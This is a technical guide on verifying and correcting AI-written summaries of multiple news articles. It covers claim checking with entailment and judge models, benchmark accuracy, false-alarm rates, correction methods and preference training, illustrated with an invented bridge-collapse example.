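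Tang and colleagues found that rewriting the claims didn't improve accuracy. Rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, and GPT-4's score stayed at 75.3. Each claim in that test was already paired with its documents, so a checker could often guess what "he" or "it" referred to. With several articles, the program first has to find the right passage, and searching for a claim like "That is 20% over" is unlikely to find it.

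The rewriting must not correct errors in the claim or introduce new ones. If the summary contains "budget cuts delayed maintenance", the rewritten claim should not add "according to a councillor", because the missing attribution is the error. Dates, quotation marks and words such as "may" also have to stay. The splitting program can skip facts, as happened in the study of Google's AI Overviews. A simple safeguard is to highlight every part of the summary that appears in some claim and read the text left unhighlighted.

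### Finding the passages

The program should search each article separately. If it took the best matches from all the articles together, a search for "15 people hurt" might return only passages from article B, and the checker would never see the figure of 12 in article A. Searching for the question behind the claim ("How many people did the collapse hurt?") makes it easier to find both figures.

Cutting articles into short passages can make a checker reject claims it would otherwise accept. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, ran the same checker on whole documents and on pieces of about 500 tokens. Among claims whose words were spread over several pieces, cutting changed the verdict from "supported" to "unsupported" for more than 10% in 8 of 11 datasets, while the opposite change always stayed below 5%. A news article of ordinary length fits into current checkers whole, so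 it can count as one passage.

Long articles still need a search, partly because each extra passage adds another chance of a false match. If an irrelevant passage has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold by mistake, and errors are independent, an unsupported claim would pass about 40% of the time when checked against 50 such passages, compared with about 6% of the time when checked against 6.

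### Who or what decides

#### Trained entailment checkers

A text entails a claim if someone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. Researchers have long trained small models to recognize entailment, usually by choosing one of three answers: the text entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. These answers correspond to "supported", "contradicted" and "absent".

SummaC, from 2022, used such a model to compare each summary sentence with each article sentence, and kept the highest score for each summary sentence. AlignScore followed in 2023, with 355 million parameters and 4.7 million training examples. These small checkers could compete with much larger models at the time. Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds on six collections of single-article news summaries in *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*. The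 version of SummaC without extra training beat ChatGPT on four of the six.

Both older checkers had trouble when the evidence for a claim was spread over several sentences. Tang and colleagues therefore created training examples that required combining sentences. In one method, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim that supported the fact only when read together. It then wrote one document containing both sentences and another that left one out. For the claim "The mayor of Lomar promised an inquiry", the sentences could be "Ana Ruiz promised an inquiry" and "Ruiz is the mayor of Lomar". A document without the second sentence would not support the claim.

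MiniCheck-FT5, a model with 770 million parameters, was trained on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 older examples. It scored within a point of GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck-FT5 and $107 with GPT-4.

MiniCheck gives "contradicted" and "absent" claims the same label because contradictions were rare in the data, so it can't produce the conflict scores in the procedure above. A newsroom would need a three-label entailment model or a judge model for those scores.

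#### Judge models

A judge model receives the claim, the passages and an instruction. It costs more, but it can give reasons and follow rules about attribution. A prompt for the Lomar articles might be:

```
Use only the articles below. Ignore what you know from elsewhere,
even if it shows that the claim is true.

For each article, answer SUPPORTS, CONTRADICTS or SILENT,
and copy the sentence that decides it.

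If an article gives the statement only as someone's opinion, accusation or forecast, and the claim leaves that person out, the checker should answer SILENT and add "attribution missing".

Claim: [claim]
[Article A | outlet | date]
[text]
[further articles in the same form]
```

Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, used a different method to distinguish details the article contradicts from details it doesn't mention. A model writes yes-or-no questions about the summary and answers each one twice, once from the summary and once from the article. When the answer from the summary is "yes", a "no" from the article means the two conflict, and an "unknown" means the detail is absent from the article. Applying this to several articles would mean answering each question from every article separately.

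Putting examples in the prompt seems to help more reliably when a model is acting as a judge than when it is writing summaries. Seo and colleagues gave 12 models nine worked examples each, and 11 of them improved. But examples can end up in the output here too. When Gilhuly and Shahzad put specific sample questions in their prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo often copied them word for word, even when they had nothing to do with the summary, so the researchers replaced the questions with generic placeholders.

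A judge should come from a different developer than the model that wrote the summary. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* found systematic bias when models assessed their own summaries, and Gilhuly and Shahzad note that this bias often favors the model's own text.

By late 2026, several companies also sold an intermediate option called decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. According to Hobbs and Hinson, these models held the top five places on the main leaderboard for checkers in November 2026.

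### The rule for several articles

With several articles, a claim needs support from only one of them. The standard rule is therefore to take the highest score over all articles i and passages j:

support(claim) = max over i, j of score(passage i,j ; claim)

Averaging the scores across articles would give a low score to a true claim that only one of ten articles reports, and taking the lowest score would require every article to contain the claim.

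A claim that draws on two articles can fail this test, and splitting it doesn't always help. "The number of people hurt is three more than first reported", for example, contains only one fact. If the highest score is below the threshold, the program joins the best passages from each pair of articles and tests the claim again:

joined support(claim) = max over i, k of score(passage i + passage k ; claim)

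Three articles form 3 pairs and ten form 45, so it makes sense to check against joined pairs only the claims that failed the first step. Tang and colleagues suggest joining several documents but didn't need to for their data. No published test on news seems to show how well this second step works. It probably increases the risk of false links, since joining articles B and C puts the rust and the budget cuts side by side. An editor should read every claim that passes only when articles are joined.

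#### Claims 2, 3 and 5

The scores in this table are invented to show how the procedure works.

| Claim | Article A | Article B | Article C | Joined passages | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. The collapse hurt 15 people | Conflict 0.93 | Support 0.97 | Neither | Not needed | Disputed |
| 3. Ruiz said "This should never have happened" | Support 0.12 | Neither | Neither | Support 0.10 | Absent |
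| 5. Budget cuts delayed maintenance | Neither | Neither | Support 0.85 | Not needed | Supported (wrong) |

**Claim 2** would pass under the highest-score rule alone, because 0.97 is well above the threshold and the rule ignores article A. The separate conflict score reveals the disagreement but not which figure to use. If the summary had said 12 people were hurt, A would support it and B would contradict it, and the verdict would still be "disputed". The program should therefore show both passages with their dates, so an editor can recognize the 15 as an update.

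No article or pair of articles supports **Claim 3**. A judge model might label it "contradicted" because article A contains a different quote, but the mayor could have said both things on the same day, so the correct label is "absent". An exact search for the quote would have found the same error with very little compute.

**Claim 5** is the most dangerous kind of mistake because its wording matches article C almost exactly. Godbole and Jia found that checkers often rely on shared words. The five checkers they tested caught only about half of the unsupported claims among those that overlapped most with their source. To catch claim 5, the program also has to check whether each claim that passes has lost its attribution. This second check changes the verdict to "absent" and adds a note that the attribution is missing.

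### How accurate the checkers are

The main benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have compared with source documents. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* defines the task as deciding whether the given text logically supports a statement. The usual measure is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims kept + share of unsupported claims caught) ÷ 2

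Guessing gives 50%. These are results from 2024 and from November 2026, with separate columns for two sets of single-article news summaries:

| Checker | Year of result | Average | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, no extra training | 2024 | 67.9 | 51.1 | 61.5 |
| AlignScore | 2024 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 71.4 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 2024 | 74.7 | 69.9 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 75.3 | 66.7 | 76.5 |
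| Clef | 2026 | 79.0 | 67.3 | 75.7 |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 79.5 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 75.0 |

The averages for 2024 cover ten datasets and those for 2026 cover eleven, so only the news columns can be compared directly. They show little progress. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, the small MiniCheck model from 2024 scored higher than two of the leading systems of 2026. GauntletScore did much better, but the test has only 57 unsupported summaries, of which it detected 33. The 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore's result runs from about 70 to 83.

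A single strong model may do as well as the whole GauntletScore system. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Hobbs and Hinson compared the system with one of its components, a general-purpose model given a single instruction. The full system scored 80.0 and the model alone scored 79.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

#### Equal scores, different errors

Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can be useful for different jobs. Averaged over the eleven datasets, GauntletScore accepts 82% of supported claims and flags 77% of unsupported ones. One of its decision models accepts 89% and flags 67%. GauntletScore is better for an editor who wants to miss as few unsupported claims as possible, while the decision model wastes less of the editor's time because it flags fewer supported claims.

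The verdicts also vary with the kind of text. GauntletScore accepts 95% of supported CNN/DailyMail summaries but only 65% of supported XSum summaries, which paraphrase their articles much more. So if examples in the prompt lead a model to paraphrase more, a checker may reject more of its claims even if they are all supported.

Checkers often disagree about which claims are wrong. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4 Turbo with a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. The two checkers had similar average scores (76.2 and 77.4), but in 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims rejected by at least one checker were rejected by both.

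Agreement between models is therefore informative. When two decision models in Hobbs and Hinson's test both accepted a claim with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this happened for only a fifth of the claims (5,911 of 29,320).

#### Faulty benchmark labels

Some of the checkers' apparent errors are errors in the benchmarks. Of the 1,749 examples that Seo and colleagues kept for their study, 6.7% had a wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 76 to 86, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine models.

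The review changed the CNN/DailyMail sample most. The sample began with 47 supported and 47 unsupported examples, and only 21 unsupported ones remained after the review. If the rest of that dataset is similar, the scores in the table's CNN/DailyMail column are even less reliable than the small number of examples suggests.

The cleaned scores are probably somewhat too high. The reviewers looked only at examples where a model's answer differed from the label and three judge models approved its reasoning. They read that reasoning before deciding, which could have influenced them. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of review a permanent process for research reports. A checker that disputes a label has to submit evidence, and the benchmark changes if an auditor agrees.

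#### Benchmarks with several news articles

LLM-AggreFact has no cases that require combining evidence from several documents, so a high score there doesn't show that a checker can do this. The collection by Wan and colleagues is closer to the task, as the only benchmark described here that contains multi-document news. It includes 90 summaries from Multi-News and 377 examples from DiverseSumm, along with six datasets of other material.

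The collection also gives the only direct test of the highest-score rule on such news, and the results are poor. This is the balanced accuracy for each way of combining the articles:

| Method | GPT-4o, Multi-News | GPT-4o, DiverseSumm | MiniCheck, Multi-News | MiniCheck, DiverseSumm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All articles at once | 52.2 | 57.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lowest score | 50.0 | 50.3 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
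| Average score | 46.3 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 |
| Highest score | 60.0 | 53.0 | 54.7 | 43.5 |

Across all eight datasets, using the highest score was the best method for MiniCheck and nearly the best for GPT-4o, but on DiverseSumm it was the worst for MiniCheck. The summaries come from models no newer than GPT-4, and 90 examples are too few to rank the methods on Multi-News.

Even so, the rule has an advantage over giving a judge all the articles at once, because checking them one at a time removes the effect of their order. When Wan and colleagues changed only the order of the articles, GPT-4o's score on Multi-News varied between 52.2 and 60.0. Results on single articles suggest that newer checkers would do better than these, but nobody seems to have published late-2026 results for several news articles.

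### True but unsupported details

Judge models have particular trouble with details that are true but not in the source. Qi and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,336 news summaries called FHSumBench to measure this. They took correct summaries and inserted short descriptions of people or places, some true ("Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom") and some false ("a city in America"). The judge had to decide whether each summary was faithful and whether it was factual. GPT-4o gave both answers correctly in these shares of cases:

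| Summary | Plain instruction | Three examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a true but unsupported detail | 41% | 47% | 22% |
| With a false detail | 95% | 89% | 94% |
| With no added detail | 51% | 48% | 73% |

GPT-4o may have noticed more than 41% of the true additions. If it called one unfaithful and also false, it got the second answer wrong but would still have alerted an editor. The results with step-by-step reasoning allow a rough estimate of how many it missed. There, GPT-4o was wrong on 78% of the true additions. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of these errors and found that it had accepted the whole summary in 63% of them, so about half of the true additions probably passed unnoticed.

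One summary of an article about a health study added that Scotland is a "home nation of the United Kingdom". In its reasoning, GPT-4o classed the phrase as true but irrelevant, then rated the summary faithful. Instructing the judge to check only whether the article supports each claim, and to copy a supporting sentence, might prevent this error, because the article contains no such sentence. The benchmark didn't test that instruction.

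The inserted details are also milder than many real ones, since few editors would object to a reader learning where Belfast is.

### How well people agree

A checker can't agree with people more consistently than people agree with each other. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, three people checked each summary sentence for errors. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.67 for news and 0.58 overall. The raters saw a language model's arguments for and against each sentence and its tentative verdict, which could have made their answers more alike.

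Agreement is lower on difficult cases. Two reviewers gave the same assessment for only 52.4% of the 344 disputed examples that Seo and colleagues inspected. For many of the ambiguous ones, the assessment depended on what a reader can be expected to know. In one, the article mentioned "United" and the summary used "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United.

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked people and models to mark the exact words that were wrong in short descriptions of hotels. Two groups of crowd workers marked errors in 496 descriptions, and GPT-4o and Gemma 3 marked the same texts. This table shows how much the marks overlapped, as an F1 score from 0 to 1 that counts any shared words as a match:

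| Comparison | Longer source texts | Shorter source texts |
|---|---|---|
| One human group with the other | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o with the human groups | 0.19 and 0.26 | 0.27 and 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 with the human groups | 0.16 and 0.16 | 0.20 and 0.23 |

Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that models are unreliable judges for this task. GPT-4o marked too many errors (258 and 298, compared with 144 to 176 for each human group), while another model, o3-mini, marked very few. But the human marks were a poor standard for comparison. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed two simple attention checks, and experts who reviewed a sample of the marks found that slightly over half did not identify a real error. On the shorter texts, GPT-4o matched each human group about as well as the groups matched each other.

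The low overlap therefore reflects the crowd workers as much as the models. A newsroom that wants reliable labels should have two trained editors check each claim independently, then discuss and resolve any differences.

### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate checker raises many false alarms if most claims are sound. Take 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported, and a checker that catches 80% of the unsupported claims and passes 96% of the sound ones:

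- It catches 40 of the 50 unsupported claims and misses 10.
- It passes 912 of the 950 sound claims and wrongly flags 38.
- It raises 78 flags in total, of which 40 (51%) are right.

This checker would have a balanced accuracy of 88%, well above any on the leaderboard. With the rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured, the same 1,000 claims would give these results:

| Checker | Catches | Passes | Flags | Correct flags | Missed |
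|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 96% | 78 | 40 (51%) | 10 |
| GauntletScore, CNN/DailyMail rates | 58% | 95% | 76 | 29 (38%) | 21 |
| One decision model, average rates | 67% | 89% | 137 | 33 (24%) | 17 |
| GauntletScore, average rates | 77% | 82% | 211 | 39 (18%) | 11 |

In the last row, an editor would read more than five flagged claims to find one real error. That is still much less work than reading all 1,000 claims, but editors who see mostly false alarms may stop taking the flags seriously.

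#### Estimating the true rate

The flags also distort the error rate. In the first example, the checker flags 7.8% of claims although only 5% are unsupported. The apparent rate combines correct and false flags:

apparent rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × (1 − pass rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (apparent rate + pass rate − 1) ÷ (catch rate + pass rate − 1)

With the numbers from the example:

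(0.078 + 0.96 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.038 ÷ 0.76 = 0.05

The correction is exact only if both rates are exact, and a small error in the pass rate changes the result a lot. If the real pass rate were 94%, the same 7.8% would mean a true rate of only 2.4%. At 92%, the formula would give a negative number. If an editor checks 200 sound claims and estimates a pass rate of 96%, the margin of error is about 2.7 points either way, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%, even if the catch rate is exactly right.

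Godbole and Jia tested this correction on summaries and answers from six language models. They measured the checker's catch and pass rates on one model's output, then used them to correct the estimated error rates of the other five. The correction helped in only one of four datasets. It increased the average mistake in the estimated rate from 3.9 to 15.3 percentage points for summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, and from 3.0 to 10.5 for recent news. It did worst when they measured the catch and pass rates on the most faithful model, whose output had too few unsupported claims for a good estimate of the catch rate.

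Adjusting the threshold worked better. Godbole and Jia set it so that the checker flagged the same share of claims as people had in the labelled sample. The average error then fell to 1.9 points for CNN/DailyMail and 2.3 for recent news. This method requires a checker that returns a score, so it doesn't work with a judge model that outputs only yes or no.

Rates for whole summaries are even less reliable than rates for single claims, because one wrong verdict can change the result for an entire summary. In a set of interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated a system's share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points, and its share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim by up to 29.8 points. Anyone who uses a checker to compare two prompts should therefore have people label a sample of claims from each prompt. Each sample should preferably have at least 100 claims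 and include many that the checker flagged, and the estimated rates should be corrected for the extra flagged claims.

### What a person should still read

An editor should read every flagged or disputed claim next to the source passage that best matches it, and do the same for claims that pass only after the program combines two articles. In the first example, 1,000 claims come from about 143 summaries, so 78 flags is roughly one for every two summaries.

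The 10 missed errors are harder to find because they are among the 922 claims that passed. A random sample of 100 of those claims has about a one in three chance of containing none of the errors. Sampling is useful for tracking the checker's accuracy over time, but checking the riskiest claims is a better way to catch errors before publication. That means checking all quotes and figures, and any sentence that assigns blame, gives a cause or reports an opinion, even if the checker accepted them.

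If each of the 10 missed errors were in a different summary, 7% of the summaries would still contain one after the automatic check. This is a good reason for a newsroom to have someone read each summary in full alongside the articles before publishing it. That person can also notice when the main news is missing, which checking the summary's claims cannot detect.

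## Correcting a summary after the check

Many flags are false alarms, so an editor should confirm each one before changing anything. If the articles don't support the claim, the editor can delete it, attribute it, replace it with what the articles contain, or have the model write a new summary.

### What each option risks

Deletion works for claim 7 in the Lomar summary because the articles contain no earlier estimate to compare with the 4 million euros. But deleting a claim can distort the text around it. Suppose article C also included the ministry's denial of the accusation about budget cuts, and the summary reported both. If the check wrongly flagged the denial as unsupported and an editor deleted it, the summary would report only the accusation.

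Attributing claim 5, the accusation, to the councillor corrects it, but this method works only if someone in the articles made the claim. Changing claim 7 to "The ministry said repairs would cost 20% more than first estimated" makes it worse, because it adds a false statement about the ministry to an invented figure.

Replacement suits claim 3 because article A contains the mayor's real quote. However, a program can replace a claim using the wrong passage. If it searches for text that contradicts claim 2, it will find the figure 12 in article A and may replace the newer figure with this older one.

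A new summary makes sense when the errors run through the whole text, for example when the model has confused two accidents. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) includes a prompt for this, with the instruction to "resolve all flagged deficiencies while maintaining factual accuracy and completeness". A rewrite can introduce errors into claims that had passed the check, so the new summary needs a full check. After an edit to one sentence, only that sentence and the ones next to it need checking.

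### Automatic deletion

A program could delete every flagged claim, but the number of sound claims lost would depend on the checker. If 50 of 1,000 claims were unsupported, deleting all the claims flagged at GauntletScore's average error rates would cut the unsupported share from 5% to about 1.4%. It would also remove 172 of the 950 sound claims, or 18%.

Belem and colleagues tried four simple filters on their summaries of two documents. They measured the change in the F1 score, which here combines the accuracy of a summary's points with its coverage of the reference points. These are the changes for news, in percentage points:

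| Filter | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the first five points | +2.51 | +1.69 | +0.42 |
| Remove points unrelated to the subtopic | −2.61 | −1.49 | −1.95 |
| Remove points that only restate the subtopic | −1.19 | −1.19 | −0.86 |
| Remove repeated points | −0.49 | −0.28 | −0.98 |

At best, the filters lowered the hallucination rate by 7 percentage points, and they removed up to 6% of the relevant content. Off-topic points were among the most common errors, yet removing them did the most harm. Belem and colleagues suspect that the models sorting the points often misclassified them. Many points also mixed useful and useless information, so a filter that kept or removed whole points couldn't separate the two.

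Keeping the first five points probably worked because later points were less accurate and five was close to the average number of reference points for two news articles. For sets of ten articles, five points would cover only about 54% of the reference points even if each matched a different one, so the cutoff would have to increase with the number of articles.

These filters mostly target padding, and none of them checks for invented details. The small gains therefore don't show how well deletion works on a false quote or figure.

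### Rewriting the faulty part

*Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (Lee, Li and Ouyang, 2025) compared deletion with rewriting in a test on single news articles. The same model acted as critic and editor, in separate sessions. The critic scored a summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5. If the score was below 5, the editor found the unsupported words and rewrote the summary. The critic then scored the new version, and the cycle continued for up to five rounds.

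The summaries came from older systems and covered articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum. For comparison, the researchers ran CompEdit, a method that shortens a summary to remove names and other details missing from the article. Three automatic checkers scored the results, with higher scores meaning more faithful:

| Version | QAFactEval | DAE | FactCC | Word overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
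| Original summary | 2.43 | 0.795 | 0.374 | 36.4 |
| Deletion (CompEdit) | 2.68 | 0.786 | 0.370 | 31.0 |
| Rewriting, Mixtral 8x7B | 3.50 | 0.941 | 0.403 | 31.2 |
| Rewriting, Llama 3.3 70B | 3.64 | 0.803 | 0.392 | 31.7 |

Rewriting improved all three scores, while deletion improved only one. But the gain from rewriting varied by checker. Llama's versions had the best scores on QAFactEval but were barely better than the originals on DAE.

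The lower word overlap could mean that the edited summaries lost real news, or that they lost unsupported details that the reference summaries also contain. The study didn't measure coverage directly. Its prompts did set the number of sentences, which at least kept the editor from dropping a difficult sentence without replacing it.

Far fewer edits succeeded when the researchers ran the critic and the editor in the same session. Repeated rounds also helped, with results improving by about 50% between the first and last. However, the loop stops when the critic accepts the summary, and even the best critic had a balanced accuracy of only about 75%. *ReFeed* (2025) also lists noisy feedback as a weakness of automatic refinement, along with the risk of correcting one quality at the expense of others.

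### Why outside evidence can mislead

Some correction systems search the web for evidence. Suppose the ministry's website gives the first estimate for the Lomar bridge as 3.5 million euros. A system that found this page would change "20% over the first estimate" to "14%". The summary would become more factual but no more faithful to the three articles. If a search found a Wednesday report of 17 people hurt, the correction could make claim 2 contradict the articles.

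*Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) tested two such systems, CoVe and RARR, on 819 summaries of news from 2023. The dataset's creators had changed names and other words in correct summaries to introduce errors. Both systems used GPT-4o mini to write questions about the summary, answer them from some source of evidence, and revise the text.

In this table, "contradiction" is the average probability, estimated by an entailment model, that the revised summary conflicts with the correct one. "Factuality" is a judge model's score out of 100.

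| Evidence | CoVe, contradiction | CoVe, factuality | RARR, contradiction | RARR, factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 42% | 45 | 40% | 62 |
| Google snippets | 34% | 50 | 32% | 56 |
| Bing snippets | 35% | 46 | 35% | 60 |
| DuckDuckGo snippets | 41% | 42 | 40% | 49 |
| The original article | 18% | 63 | 19% | 67 |

The original article was clearly the best evidence. Vladika and colleagues conclude that correction needs external search. Bing snippets raised RARR's overall quality score from 65 to 69, but its factuality score was lower with every search engine than with no search.

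One summary in the test was about the arrest of the founder of Ozy Media, a digital start-up. CoVe, using Bing, added that the company had shut down and that its chairman had stepped down, neither of which was in the correct summary. It also reported the arrest and then wrote that there was no information about it. RARR changed only a few words.

RARR stayed closer to the original than CoVe did. Vladika and colleagues attribute this to RARR's prompt having six examples while CoVe's had none. That is plausible, since examples can show a model how small an edit should be, but the two systems' instructions also differed. In a small test with 10 summaries, 25 people rated RARR's versions 0.68 for quality and CoVe's 0.54.

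*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that combines evidence from the article, Wikipedia and the web. Two models from different developers judge each claim, and a third makes small edits. Xie and Ni report better factual consistency on the same kind of planted errors. They warn that heavy rewriting can change a story's emphasis even when every fact is right. Their system edits a claim only when there is enough evidence against it, so it would probably keep a true detail that the article never mentions.

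The correction prompt should include only the articles being summarized. If an outside source shows that an article is wrong, the editor can add a note that names the source.

### Choosing the passages first

Another approach reverses the order of the work. Instead of writing a summary and then looking for support, the model picks the supporting passages and writes from them. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, tested this on sets of news articles, including some from Multi-News, using Google's Gemini and example-based prompts. The method has three steps:

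1. The model copies out the important passages. A program searches for each one in the articles and drops any it can't find.
2. The model groups the passages, with one group for each sentence of the summary.
3. The model writes each sentence from its group, taking the earlier sentences into account.

Each sentence then comes with its own evidence. The version that people evaluated combined the last two steps in one prompt. It cited an average of 75 tokens per sentence, compared with 844 when an ordinary prompt asked Gemini to cite whole articles. Annotators needed 22 seconds instead of 47 to check the text.

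The cited passages fully supported 79.9% of the sentences, compared with 89.3% when the model cited whole articles. A short passage is a stricter test than a full article, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the method produced more unsupported details. Of 109 sentences that failed, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the next one. The model could still see the text around the chosen passages, so it wasn't writing from them alone.

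Anything the model doesn't select in the first step is likely to be missing from the summary. Word overlap with the human summaries fell from 19.0 for an ordinary Gemini summary to 16.7 when the model ran the three steps separately, although it was 19.5 for the combined version. A passage can also lose its context. If the model selects "budget cuts delayed maintenance" from article C but not the words that introduce the councillor, the summary can repeat the error in claim 5 with a citation that seems to support it. The selection prompt should therefore ask for the speaker and date with each statement.

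### Building a timeline in stages

Lyu and colleagues try to prevent errors in summaries of stories that run for weeks, both when the model summarizes each article and when it merges the summaries by date. In their system, NTS-CoT, the model first answers five questions about each article: what happened, who was involved, where, when and with what result. It then writes the article's summary from its answers and the full text.

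After grouping the summaries by event, the system ranks the dates with this formula:

score of a date = α × mentions of the date + (1 − α) × article summaries in its event group

α sets the relative weight of the two counts. Dates with low scores are left out of the timeline, along with everything that happened on them. In the Lomar example, only article B mentions the 2019 inspection, so a short timeline could easily omit it.

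The researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the five questions, the word-overlap score on one of three collections fell from 0.116 to 0.092, and the system chose dates less accurately on all three. Without the step that looks for causes when merging, the overlap scores fell by no more than 0.003. Since that step can also create false causal links, a newsroom could reasonably leave it out.

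When people compared 217 dated summaries from NTS-CoT and an earlier system, they preferred NTS-CoT for faithfulness in 68% of cases and for completeness in 54%, though the completeness result could be chance. This suggests that the gain in faithfulness didn't come from leaving things out. But the researchers didn't repeat their count of unfaithful summaries with the new system, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

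The same experiments include a rare comparison of prompts with and without an example for summarizing multiple news articles. Adding one example raised the overlap score on all three collections, for instance from 0.068 to 0.091 on a collection about crises. As in the older tests, a higher overlap score doesn't show whether the summaries became more faithful.

### Training the model to prefer faithful summaries

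A newsroom that runs its own model can change the model instead of each summary. In preference training, the developer collects pairs of summaries of the same article, one more faithful than the other, and adjusts the model to make the better one more likely. A common method, direct preference optimization, minimizes this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P_new(better) ÷ P_old(better)) − log(P_new(worse) ÷ P_old(worse))])

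P_old and P_new are the probabilities the model gives a summary before and during training, β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the better summary and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.41.

#### Making the pairs

*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) starts with a reference summary and damages a copy of it. A program finds the names and similar details, and a language model replaces them with false ones. The model then paraphrases some sentences and adds unsupported information. This method treats the reference summary as correct, so it would train a model wrongly on references that contain unsupported details, as many of XSum's do.

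*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) describes a preference-learning method that needs no reference summaries. The model writes two very similar summaries of each article, and two automatic checkers score both. The researchers keep a pair only if the checkers agree on which summary is better, which removes 27% to 37% of the pairs.

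Both methods keep the two summaries similar in style, so the main difference for the model to learn is factual. Putting more errors in the worse summaries doesn't always improve training. In the *TrueBrief* experiments, a small model's faithfulness score was 0.77 when the worse summaries had moderate amounts of added information, and 0.74 when training also included heavily altered ones.

#### Faithfulness and coverage

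Lakara and colleagues scored faithfulness as the share of supported claims, and had a judge model rate completeness from 1 to 5:

| Qwen2.5 model | Faithfulness, before | Faithfulness, after | Completeness, before | Completeness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.77 | 2.57 | 2.66 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.86 | 3.22 | 3.20 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 3.30 | 3.43 |
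| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 3.30 | 3.80 |

The models didn't become more faithful by leaving out more. But for the two larger models, ordinary training on reference summaries raised faithfulness just as much, so the pairs added little.

Lakara and colleagues found that shorter summaries tend to score higher for faithfulness, so they also average faithfulness and completeness into one score. But this average can hide a serious problem, such as an invented quote, if the summary is very complete. It is safer to set a minimum score for faithfulness first and then compare the completeness of the summaries that meet it.

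Ye and colleagues found a clearer trade-off. On XSum, an automatic faithfulness score rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART, but only from 86.1 to 88.7 for a newer Llama model. When ChatGPT compared the Llama summaries for overall quality, it preferred those from the specially trained model in only 42% of cases. Its explanations suggested that the trained models avoided errors by leaving out details. Because automatic checkers provided both the training signal and the main results, part of the gain may also come from wording that checkers are more likely to accept.

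Other researchers try to preserve coverage during training. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* uses feedback on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness together. *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization* has a model criticize and revise its own summaries, then builds training pairs from the results. It reports more faithful summaries on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum, with no loss on other measures. A newsroom could make similar pairs from its editors' corrections. It would need to test the trained model on summaries that combine several articles, because all these tests used single documents.

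### The corrected Lomar summary

The Lomar summary needs only small edits:

| Original claim | Correction |
|---|---|
| 1. The bridge collapsed | None |
| 2. The collapse hurt 15 people | Date the figure and add the earlier count |
| 3. Ruiz said "This should never have happened" | Replace with the quote in article A |
| 4. An inspection found rust in 2019 | None |
| 5. Budget cuts delayed maintenance | Attribute to the councillor |
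| 6. Repairs will cost 4 million euros | Attribute to the ministry |
| 7. That is 20% over the first estimate | Delete |

These changes lengthen the summary from 40 words to 55, not counting the article labels. If the limit were 50 words, the Monday count would be the best thing to cut, because the newer figure and its date are enough. Cutting the councillor's name from the accusation would bring back the original error.

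The letters show which article supports each claim. An editor can remove the letters before publication but should keep a labelled copy in case a reader questions a detail.

> A bridge in Lomar has collapsed (A). The count of people hurt was 12 on Monday (A) and 15 by Tuesday (B). "We will find out why," said mayor Ana Ruiz (A). An inspection in 2019 found rust (B). An opposition councillor said budget cuts had delayed maintenance (C). The ministry estimates that repairs will cost 4 million euros (C).
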